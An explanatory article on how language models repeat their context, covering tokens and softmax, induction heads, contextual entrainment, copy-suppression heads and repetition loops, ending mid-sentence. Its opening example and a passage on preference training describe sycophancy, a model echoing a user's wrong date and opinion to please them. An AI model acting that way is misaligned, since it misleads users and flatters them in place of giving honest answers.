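# How language models repeat their inputs: copied wording, style, errors and opinions

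## How a language model uses its context

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its context is all the text available to it for each prediction: the developer's instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the part of the answer it has already written. Language models tend to reproduce what their context contains, from single words to whole opinions.

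Suppose a user types "the eiffel tower is a giant rusty coat hanger. it went up in 1899 and paris should have torn it down lol. what was it for?" The model replies "the giant rusty coat hanger went up in 1899 for a world's fair, and yeah, honestly, paris should have torn it down." The model is right about the world's fair, but it took nearly everything else in the reply from the user, including the lower case, the nickname, the opinion and the wrong date (the tower was finished in 1889).

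The coat hanger is repeated wording, the same words in the same order. The lower case and the "yeah, honestly" are repeated style. Style is a property of the text as a whole, so a reply can match a user's style without sharing a phrase with the message. The date is a repeated error, since the tower opened in 1889, which can be checked in any reference book. The view that Paris should have torn the tower down can't be checked that way, so it is a repeated opinion. The concern is that the model might have praised the tower to a user who loved it. A reply can repeat some of these things without the others. For example, it could keep the joke and correct the date, or correct the date in the user's breezy tone and take no side on demolition. Errors can also come from a retrieved document or the model's own earlier output.

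### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which most are complete words and roughly 30 to 40 per cent are fragments. A model can build a rare name from these fragments.

For each prediction the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

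P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Take an invented case with only three candidates for the tower's date, and treat each year as a single token. If 1889 has a logit of 4, 1899 a logit of 3 and 1900 a logit of 1, the probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. Now let the user's message add 2 to the logit of 1899. The probabilities become 27, 72 and 1 per cent, and the wrong year is the favourite. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(2), or about 7.4, so a modest push can reverse an answer when the alternatives are close. The same push does little to a token that starts far behind.

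The program then selects a token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the context and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that training differs from use here. During the first stage of training, the next step always starts from the correct token in the document, whatever the model predicted. In use, the model continues from its own output, so a wrong word becomes context for everything after it.

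### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a well-known model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that many researchers have since adopted. In their account each position in the text has a running record, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Information stays in the record unless a later layer removes it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as

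h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_mid),

where h_old is the record before the layer, Attn is the output of the attention heads, h_mid is the record once the heads have added to it, and MLP is a block (a multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query from the record at the current position and compares it with a key from each position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on its position, and softmax makes the weights sum to one. The head then takes a third list of numbers, the value, from each position, mixes the values in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current record. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it does with that information. After the last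 layer, a final step converts the record at the last position into logits.

In a transformer, earlier words affect the next one only through attention heads, except for the token immediately before it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It could not repeat a user's joke from two sentences back, because it has no attention heads to carry information forward from those earlier tokens.

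Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit, approximately, into the contributions of separate components. They can also switch a component off and measure what changes, a procedure called ablation. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a component S is

s = M(intact model) − M(model with S replaced),

where M is some measure of the output, such as the gap between the logits of 1899 and 1889. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output or its output on a different input. A good ablation also needs a control. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers set the outputs of the heads they suspected to zeros and then, separately, did the same to an equal number of other heads chosen at random. Without that comparison, a drop in performance might show only that damage of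 any kind hurts. A null result is harder to read. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run along redundant pathways, so a head can contribute to copying and still leave little trace when it goes, because other heads do the same work.

### Learning from the context

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers. Its behaviour can still change a great deal within one conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. The standard example is a short list that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and a blank. The model can infer from the two pairs that the task is translation into French.

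Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this illustration is too narrow. They count as in-context learning any case in which earlier material makes later predictions better. A plain memory task, in which the model must repeat a piece of information after a delay, is near the bottom of their spectrum. Using context to resolve a pronoun is somewhat higher. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Instructions and role prompts are higher still. For example, telling the model that a masterful French translator is about to translate a phrase improves the translation. On this view, copying is the simplest form of in-context learning and differs from following instructions more in complexity than in kind.

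### From base model to assistant

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, continues with the governor of Florida in 2006 and a senator from Arizona, and then moves on to dates and trivia. The name is correct, but the model treats the prompt as the start of a document rather than as a question. The continuation also copies the prompt's form by naming more office-holders of 2006.

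Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three parts. The first trains the model on example instructions and answers, which teaches it the format of question and reply. The second is preference training, which Lambert describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The third and newest part rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

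Preference training matters most for the repetition of opinions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave an early account of its use on a general assistant. In the usual procedure a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

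exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

which is softmax again with two candidates. The developers then adjust the assistant so that, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, preferred answers become more probable and unfavoured ones less so. In some newer pipelines another AI model makes the choices in place of people.

This training rewards answers that people liked. Those answers are often true or useful, but not always, so the training can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user more than the evidence or situation warrants. In the Eiffel Tower example, a base model might repeat the user's view because texts tend to continue as they began. An assistant might also repeat it because people rated agreeable answers highly.

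### Why training rewards copying

The first of those sources is the repetition in ordinary text. Articles return to the same people and events, conversations echo earlier turns, and computer code reuses variable names. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. That figure somewhat overstates how often copying would help, since it must include many commas and instances of "the", which a model would predict well without copying. But the earlier text is often the only good guide to names and technical terms.

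During training, the penalty for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an article introduces a little-known chemist, and the model gives the surname a probability of 1 in 20,000 on its first appearance. The penalty is about 9.9. When the chemist's first name appears again, followed by the surname, the penalty for the surname is still about 9.9 if the model ignores the context, but only about 0.1 if it uses the earlier mention to predict the surname with 90 per cent confidence. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over trillions of tokens, so it strongly favours any internal mechanism that lets the model reuse earlier text in this way.

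Context also helps a model choose between familiar options. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Michael", which could be followed by "Jordan", "Jackson" or "Faraday"; if the text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, "Jordan" is the obvious choice. Attention heads called induction heads continue a sequence the way it went before. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report that these heads develop more readily when pairs of adjacent tokens recur often, and when the first token of a pair is reliably followed by the same second token.

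This happens whether or not the context is accurate. An article that wrongly dates the tower to 1899 in its first paragraph will probably repeat the date in its fifth, and a model that predicts 1899 there has predicted the article correctly. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the document. In carefully edited text, this usually means matching the facts too, but the training loss is calculated the same way whether or not the document is accurate.

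### Copying and memorisation

Copying from the context is different from reciting text from the training data. Researchers call the information held in a model's parameters its parametric memory. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the test for this memory is whether a model can retrieve facts from its parameters alone. Sometimes a model has stored whole strings. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this rote memorisation from learning the general patterns of a language, which also allows a model to predict much of a string that was not in its training data. The paper proposes counting a string as memorised only if training on it brings the model's loss (average penalty) on the string below the lowest level reached without that training.

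The source of a repetition is sometimes obvious. A password that a user made up a minute ago can only have come from the context. If the user types the first line of a famous poem and the model supplies the second, the cue came from the context but the line came from the parameters, so this is recital. For less clear cases, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) runs each question twice, with and without the supplied text. It counts tokens that appear in the supplied text as contextual knowledge, and uses tokens that the model prefers without that text as a proxy for parametric knowledge. This works best when the two sources disagree. If a user correctly writes that something happened in 1889 and the model repeats this, the year could have come from either source.

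### When the context deserves its weight

Most copying is useful. A model that quotes a contract should reproduce its wording exactly, and one that receives three examples of a table should produce a fourth in the same format. A user's message that a meeting has moved to Thursday is a better source than any training document. Context is also the model's only source of information about events after its training data ends. Developers often supply documents for this reason, and to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* describes training a model on answers that copy heavily from the supplied text, with the aim of making it rely on that text even when it contradicts what the model has learned. That seems sensible for questions about a company's own manual, but it would also lead the model to repeat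 the wrong date, 1899, from the message about the Eiffel Tower.

*Memory vs. Context* (2026) divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds. The context may contradict the model's parametric memory, as in the Eiffel Tower case. Parts of the context may contradict each other, for instance when two retrieved documents disagree. The model's parametric memory may also be inconsistent, so that the model answers two phrasings of the same question differently.

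In all four kinds of repetition, a model can give the context more weight than it deserves. The right weight depends on how good the evidence is and what the user wants done with it. If a user the model doesn't know mentions in passing that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, the remark is weak evidence, because the actual date, 1889, is well documented. But if the user asks for a short story set in a Paris where the tower opened in 1899, the model should use that date, and if the user asks to have their message repeated word for word, the model should not correct it. Revising an answer in light of supplied information is called in-context updating, whether the revision is good or bad.

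Repetition is not a fault in itself. To judge a case of it, a researcher needs to know what the model would have produced without the passage, and whether the passage gave any reason for the change. Opinions often have no correct answer to compare against, so the best available check may be whether the model's view changes with the person asking. The easiest cases to judge are those where the context offers no reason for the change. In an effect called contextual entrainment, for example, an irrelevant word becomes more probable merely because it has appeared in the context.

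## How models copy words from their context

The kind of copying that researchers understand best needs a repeated cue, unlike contextual entrainment. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) illustrates it with the text "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which most people would finish with "Susie". A model can find the earlier "Granny" in its context and repeat the word that followed. The usual notation for this pattern is A B … A, where the model should predict B.

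### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues identified the mechanism in 2021, in very small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. It needs two heads, one in an earlier layer than the other. If each word is one token, the steps for "Granny Susie" are these:

1. At "Susie", the earlier head puts most of its weight on the token just before, "Granny", and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The record at "Susie" now holds both the token itself and a mark of its predecessor.
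2. At the second "Granny", the later head computes a query that matches any position marked with the predecessor "Granny". The key at "Susie" fits, so that position receives most of the weight.
3. The later head carries the identity of the token at that position forward and raises the logit of "Susie".

The earlier head is a previous-token head and the later one is the induction head. If x_j is the token at position j, an induction head at position i gives a large weight to position j when

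x_(j−1) = x_i,

and then promotes x_j. A transformer with a single layer has no such circuit. One of its heads could match the second "Granny" with the first, but it would then retrieve "Granny" and not the word after it, because no earlier head has marked "Susie" with its predecessor.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this fact in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) to look for induction heads in larger models, where the exact circuit is hard to trace. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and makes that token more probable. Because the sequence is random, the model can predict the second copy only from the context,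 not from its training data.

Later researchers turn this test into a score. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the sequence consists of N = 1,000 common tokens, and a head's induction score is

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1),

where the sum runs over every position i in the second copy except the last, and a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. For the short sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the second A is at position 6. The formula therefore looks at the weight on position 2, which holds B. A head that always put its full weight on the right token would score 1.

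### Evidence from training and ablation

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do more than copy names and account for most in-context learning in large models, partly by matching words that are related but not identical. For example, a head might match a word with its French equivalent earlier in the text, then raise the probability of a translation of the word that followed the French one.

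Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This measure rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted with them. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads, but they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

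Gonon and colleagues reproduced the abrupt change in a cleaner setting. Their "tokens" are vectors of random numbers, so the model has no stored word pairs to rely on. Its only clue is that the last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at an unpredictable position. The model has to find that earlier vector and output the one after it. During training, the error stayed flat, dropped sharply and flattened again. The scores for the previous-token head and the induction head rose from near chance to near 1 as the error dropped. The researchers then froze the attention layers and retrained only the input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, so the circuit had learned something more general than the statistics of the random vectors.

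*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) examined eight small open models and found a head with an induction score of at least 0.869 in every one, where a random head would score about 0.011. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, setting the top head's output to zero harmed performance on an artificial copying task more than removing any of 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP block in the same layer often did as much harm or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. That comparison is somewhat biased towards finding a larger effect for the MLP block, which is a far larger component than one head, but the result still shows that copying does not depend on attention heads alone.

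Backup heads may explain the weak results in some models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used a model's weights to sort its heads into groups, then removed the whole group where the induction heads were concentrated. The model lost almost all of its ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence. The five heads in the group that showed clear induction behaviour accounted for only 60.8 per cent of that ability. Removing the others one at a time had almost no effect, but together they accounted for much of the remainder. Removing the whole group worked in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Pythia-2.8B.

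A head's induction score is also a poor measure of how much the model depends on that head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text, and trained others with the same computing budget on natural text interspersed with short random sequences that appeared twice. The repeated sequences reliably produced more induction activity, but the models were no better overall at learning from examples. When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text, which seem to have relied on fewer heads. Even when the extra sequences repeated backwards, the models developed almost no heads that copied in reverse.

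Whether induction heads drive in-context learning depends partly on how researchers measure that learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Removing the function-vector heads hurt performance more on few-shot tasks, such as continuing a list of translations, while removing the induction heads hurt it more on the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The harm from removing induction heads grew later in the text, where there was more to copy. Induction heads therefore seem essential for reusing the details of a long document, but less so for working out what kind of answer a prompt requires.

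### Copying with fewer induction heads

An ordinary transformer must turn whatever its heads retrieve into a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi added a second route to the output, which points directly at a position in the context. This Copy-Paste head assigns a weight α(j) to each past position j. The probability it gives to a token v is the total weight on the positions where v occurred:

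p_copy(v) = Σ α(j), over all j where x_j = v.

The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocab(v) + λ p_copy(v).

At each step, the model also computes λ, the share of the prediction that comes from copying. If the ordinary output layer gives "Susie" a probability of 0.1, the Copy-Paste head gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.6, the final probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. When nothing in the context fits, the model can lower λ so that the prediction comes mainly from the ordinary output layer.

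Godey and Artzi tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on repeated random sequences. The Copy-Paste models with access to the full context predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length, while ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 it would have scored by guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. Yet the Copy-Paste models had far fewer induction heads. On sequences of 128 tokens, they had 4 heads with a score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

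The researchers attribute the Copy-Paste head's benefit to its effect on training. The signal that adjusts a model's parameters has to pass backwards through the output layer, which in an ordinary model discards over 99 per cent of the signal's magnitude. The Copy-Paste head lets much more through, particularly early in a text. When the researchers blocked that extra signal but kept the head, most of the benefit disappeared. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies. A model may need many of them because its architecture makes copying hard to learn.

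### Contextual entrainment

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of copying that works without a repeated cue. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". Putting the single word "Asia" before the sentence raises the probability of "Asia" as the completion. No earlier "of" precedes "Asia", so an induction head has nothing to match. Niu and colleagues borrowed the word "entrainment" for this pattern in a model's output, and explicitly made no comparison with human psychology.

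They used factual questions covering a range of relations, such as countries and capitals or fruits and colours, and placed four types of context before them. For a question about Greece, the types look like this:

| Type of context | Example | Word to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Japan is in Asia. | Asia |
| Irrelevant | Bananas are yellow. | yellow |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | Japan is in Africa. | Africa |

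In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, words from the context became more probable in all of these conditions. Most started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which the context could multiply by 10 to 100. Counterfactual statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, the false sentence about Japan raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true one raised that of "Asia". Even a random word became more probable, so relevance can't be the whole cause, but the difference between true and false statements shows that meaning affects the size of the increase.

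The random word is the cleanest test because some of the related prompts contain a repeated cue by accident. In one of them, the context says that bananas are white on the inside, and the question about mangoes ends in "They are". Since "are" comes just before "white" in the context, an ordinary induction head could promote "white" after the second "are". The repeated cue can't explain the extra effect of false statements, which differ from the true ones by only one word.

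*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some heads copy without the cue. The researchers replaced A B … A with C B … A, which leaves B in place but removes the earlier match for the final A. Induction heads kept only −1 to 4 per cent of their push towards B, while a separate set of copying heads kept 7 to 26 per cent. Those copying heads therefore relied mostly, but not entirely, on the cue.

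A related context can also help a model answer correctly. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". Its top answers shifted to "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, because that sentence showed what kind of answer the prompt required. Irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the logit of the correct answer in all but one of the models.

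### When a higher probability changes the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write the shift for a token w as

Δ = log p(w | context, query) − log p(w | query).

A positive Δ means that adding the context made the token more probable. If the probability of "Promotion" rises 50-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, after the word has appeared, Δ is log 50, or about 3.9. But if "Europe" has a probability of 0.9 even with the context, a model that always selects the most probable token will still output "Europe". A model that samples according to the probabilities would output "Promotion" about once in 200 attempts, up from once in 10,000.

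A much smaller rise can matter more when two answers have similar probabilities, as with the two dates for the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.50 and a wrong one 0.40. If the context adds 0.4 to the logit of the wrong answer, its probability rises to about 0.50 and that of the correct answer falls to about 0.42. The wrong answer is now more likely than the correct one, although its probability rose only 1.25-fold and Δ is about 0.22.

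In the capital-city questions that Niu and colleagues tested, distracting context made the distracting word much more likely, but the correct capital still ranked first on average, as it did without the context. The correct capital's logit was on average 10.76 above the distracting word's without the context and 7.69 above it with the context. That change raised the distracting word's odds against the correct answer by a factor of more than 20, and its average rank among all tokens rose from about 1,757th to 38th. A gap of 7.69 still makes the correct answer over 2,000 times as probable as the distracting word.

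### Entrainment heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They then used a training procedure to search for the smallest set of heads whose removal would widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word. The procedure selected 36 heads for the capital-city questions. Across all relations, the sets ranged from about 3 to just over 10 per cent of the model's heads.

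In one test, the model had to name the capital of Nigeria after a false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow. In the intact model, "Berlin" was the second most probable token and "Moscow" the fourth. With the 36 heads turned off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Only "Moscow" had appeared in the context, so "Berlin" must have ranked high because of its association with Germany. These heads therefore seem to do more than copy words from the context.

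Across the test questions on capitals, switching off the heads returned the distracting word to an average rank of about 1,290th. The gap in logits grew to 13.20, wider than it had been with no distracting context. The procedure chose the heads for their ability to widen that gap, which makes the increase less surprising. However, the final test used new questions, so the result was not just a fit to the training examples. The model's performance on other facts, arithmetic, spelling correction and translation changed little.

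Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation and concluded that entrainment heads belong to particular tasks rather than to the model as a whole. Later results from Liu and Chu suggest that this is only partly true. Liu and Chu repeated the search for 16 relations in six models and collected the heads that appeared in at least half of the sets. These shared heads made up 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. Removing them roughly halved entrainment, while removing the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged.

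### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu's main subject was the copying of sentences. They took a statement such as "Paris is part of France", placed it before a question about Tokyo, and measured how much more probable the same statement became as the reply. For a sentence c of n tokens, the measure is the average shift per token:

E = 1/n × Σ [log p(c_i | c, q, c_<i) − log p(c_i | q, c_<i)],

where q is the question and c_<i is the part of the sentence before token i. In the six models they used to search for heads, E averaged 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as probable. The effect compounds. For a sentence of six tokens, the probability of the whole goes up by a factor of about 180,000. Without the shared heads, E fell to 1.11, or about 3-fold per token. Without the heads specific to each relation, it fell to 0.05.

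This measure probably combines entrainment with induction. To score "France", for example, the researchers give the model the reply as far as "Paris is part of". Those words have already appeared in the context, followed by "France", so induction heads can use them as a cue from the reply's second token onwards. Similarly, once a model generating text has copied the first few words of a sentence, induction can supply the rest. When the copied text is the model's own output, this can contribute to repetition loops.

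Sentence-level copying also affected models' free-form answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly with no context, but only 44.7 per cent after a true statement about something else. The post-trained version fell less, from 79.2 to 73.0 per cent. After a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", the base version scored 22.4 per cent and the post-trained version 55.3 per cent. These last scores are harder to interpret because the context contains an answer, so a model that repeats it may be treating the claim as evidence and not merely copying its words.

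### Larger models

Liu and Chu studied 26 models, 20 of which came from families with several sizes. Larger models generally copied sentences less. In the Qwen3 family, with opinion statements as the context, the average shift fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The corresponding increase in probability per token fell from about 50-fold to 29-fold, so the largest Qwen3 model still copied heavily.

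Over the same range, the context had a growing effect on replies that do not appear in it. Liu and Chu call any such shift distraction, and they use the word neutrally. For instance, an opinion statement about neighbours might make a supportive reply to a question about family more probable. Distraction grew from 0.06 to 0.27 in Qwen3, and the other families showed the same trend. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models extract more of a passage's topic and style and rely less on its exact words.

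Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the effect of size depends on what the context contains. They measured the change in the logit of a single word in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the context gave a false answer to the question, the shift fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the context was a random word, it rose from 0.82 to 1.97. They fitted both trends with the formula

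E(N) = a × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. In a model ten times as large, then, a false statement has a little under half the effect, and a random word has about 1.7 times the effect. The Pythia models showed the same split. Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models are better both at picking up patterns from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. A random word makes no claim, so there is nothing to reject.

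The two studies' results differ for false statements. In Liu and Chu's data, larger models copied false sentences slightly more. The difference may come from the measures, since Kukreja and colleagues looked at one word at the moment of answering, while Liu and Chu scored a whole sentence, including the words that follow easily once it has begun. The models also differ, since Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are older families that stop at 12 or 13 billion parameters. Larger models probably copy true but unhelpful sentences somewhat less, but the evidence from these older families suggests that larger models copy stray words more. Neither study includes the largest commercial systems.

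### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Given the opening "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" because the word is already in the context. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

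McDougall and colleagues checked this account against a sample of the cases in which removing the head raised the model's loss most, and 80 per cent fitted it. The head's weights fitted it too. For about 96 per cent of the vocabulary, when the model was about to predict a token, the head attended most strongly to that same token. For about 85 per cent, attending to a token put it among the ten that the head suppressed most. When the researchers removed everything the head did except these two functions, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output. The rest of the effect is unexplained, and so is the reason that training produces such heads. But they help the model, which would otherwise often repeat a recent word too confidently.

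Suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues studied sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the right completion is "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and suppressing heads partly counteract them. If a researcher removes the three copying heads, the suppressing heads have less to suppress and stop pushing "John" down, so the output changes less than the importance of the copying heads would suggest. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing earlier one. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task, and backup heads that took over the copying accounted for some of the rest.

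Even a large effect shows only that the model was using those heads on those prompts. Other components may also contribute to the copying, as the results for MLP blocks show, and the heads may do more than copy. *The Intrusion Pathway* gave five models a useful passage together with an irrelevant one and blocked the copying heads' access to both. The logit of the correct answer fell slightly in every model, by 0.026 to 0.145, so the heads had also been passing on some useful information.

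Suppressing copying does not necessarily lead a model to a better answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pythia models had to produce both combinations shown in the context and new ones. When researchers silenced the 16 attention heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on the combinations already shown fell from 66 to 26 per cent in one comparison and from 81 to 56 per cent in another. Accuracy on new combinations rose only from 3 to 7 per cent and from 5 to 11 per cent.

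## Why models get stuck repeating themselves

When a language model copies from its own output, the copy joins the context and makes another copy more likely. The model can then repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They generated the rest with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. The output attributed the discovery to researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over.

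### How a loop builds

Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of most phrases they tried, including random strings, rose with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested thousands of sentences, each repeated up to 100 times, in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles.

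Xu and colleagues found that one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens. Further copies raised it again until it levelled off, an effect they call self-reinforcement. The probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Generating text by favouring probable tokens produces such sentences, so a model's own output is especially prone to loops.

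The table below traces a loop with invented numbers. The sentence has ten tokens, and for simplicity they all have the same probability.

| Copies already in the context | Probability of each token in the next copy | Probability of the whole next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

If the program draws each token at random with these probabilities, about 28 texts in 1,000 will reach a second copy. About 10 will reach a third, 7 a fourth and 6 a sixth. Most texts escape early, but the few that don't are soon very likely to continue. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, give the general rule. If Q_j is the probability of another copy when the context already holds j, a loop with k copies survives for m more with probability

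Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1).

The outcome also depends on how the program selects tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. In the table, that is always the repeated token, so all 1,000 texts would loop without end. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a compromise between greedy decoding and purely random sampling, called nucleus sampling or top-p. The program draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This excludes the thousands of unlikely tokens that can make purely random sampling incoherent, but still leaves a choice when several tokens are plausible.

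Top-p can also trap a model in a loop. Once the repeated token reaches probability p by itself, the program discards every alternative. With p at 0.9, the loop in the table becomes inescapable at two copies. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They tested eleven post-trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. With p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, compared with none when top-p was off.

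A loop can still last a long time without a lock. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured text such as tables and lists, and 59 of 360 outputs looped until they reached the length limit under the model's recommended settings. Turning off the filters only reduced this to 53. The temperature was still 0.6, so the program divided every logit by 0.6 before applying softmax, which made the most likely token even more probable. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the number fell to 24.

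Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that as a loop continues, some of the model's attention heads narrow their focus to the most recent stretch of repeated text. Programs that run language models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and some save memory by discarding the entries that receive the least attention. During a loop, this can remove the entries for older, more varied text that might help the model stop repeating itself. When the researchers detected loops and deleted the repeated text's entries, the share of outputs that looped fell by over 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops.

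### Training text or the trained network?

Self-reinforcement explains how a loop grows, but not why models tend to repeat themselves. They can't be directly imitating people, who almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues put the rate in Wikipedia text at 0.02 per cent.

One explanation is that models learn from milder repetition in their training text. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) blamed words that many other words are likely to lead to, since a model can easily return to them and begin the same stretch again. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested the role of training text more directly. Their main measure is the share of adjacent token pairs that repeat earlier pairs in the same text:

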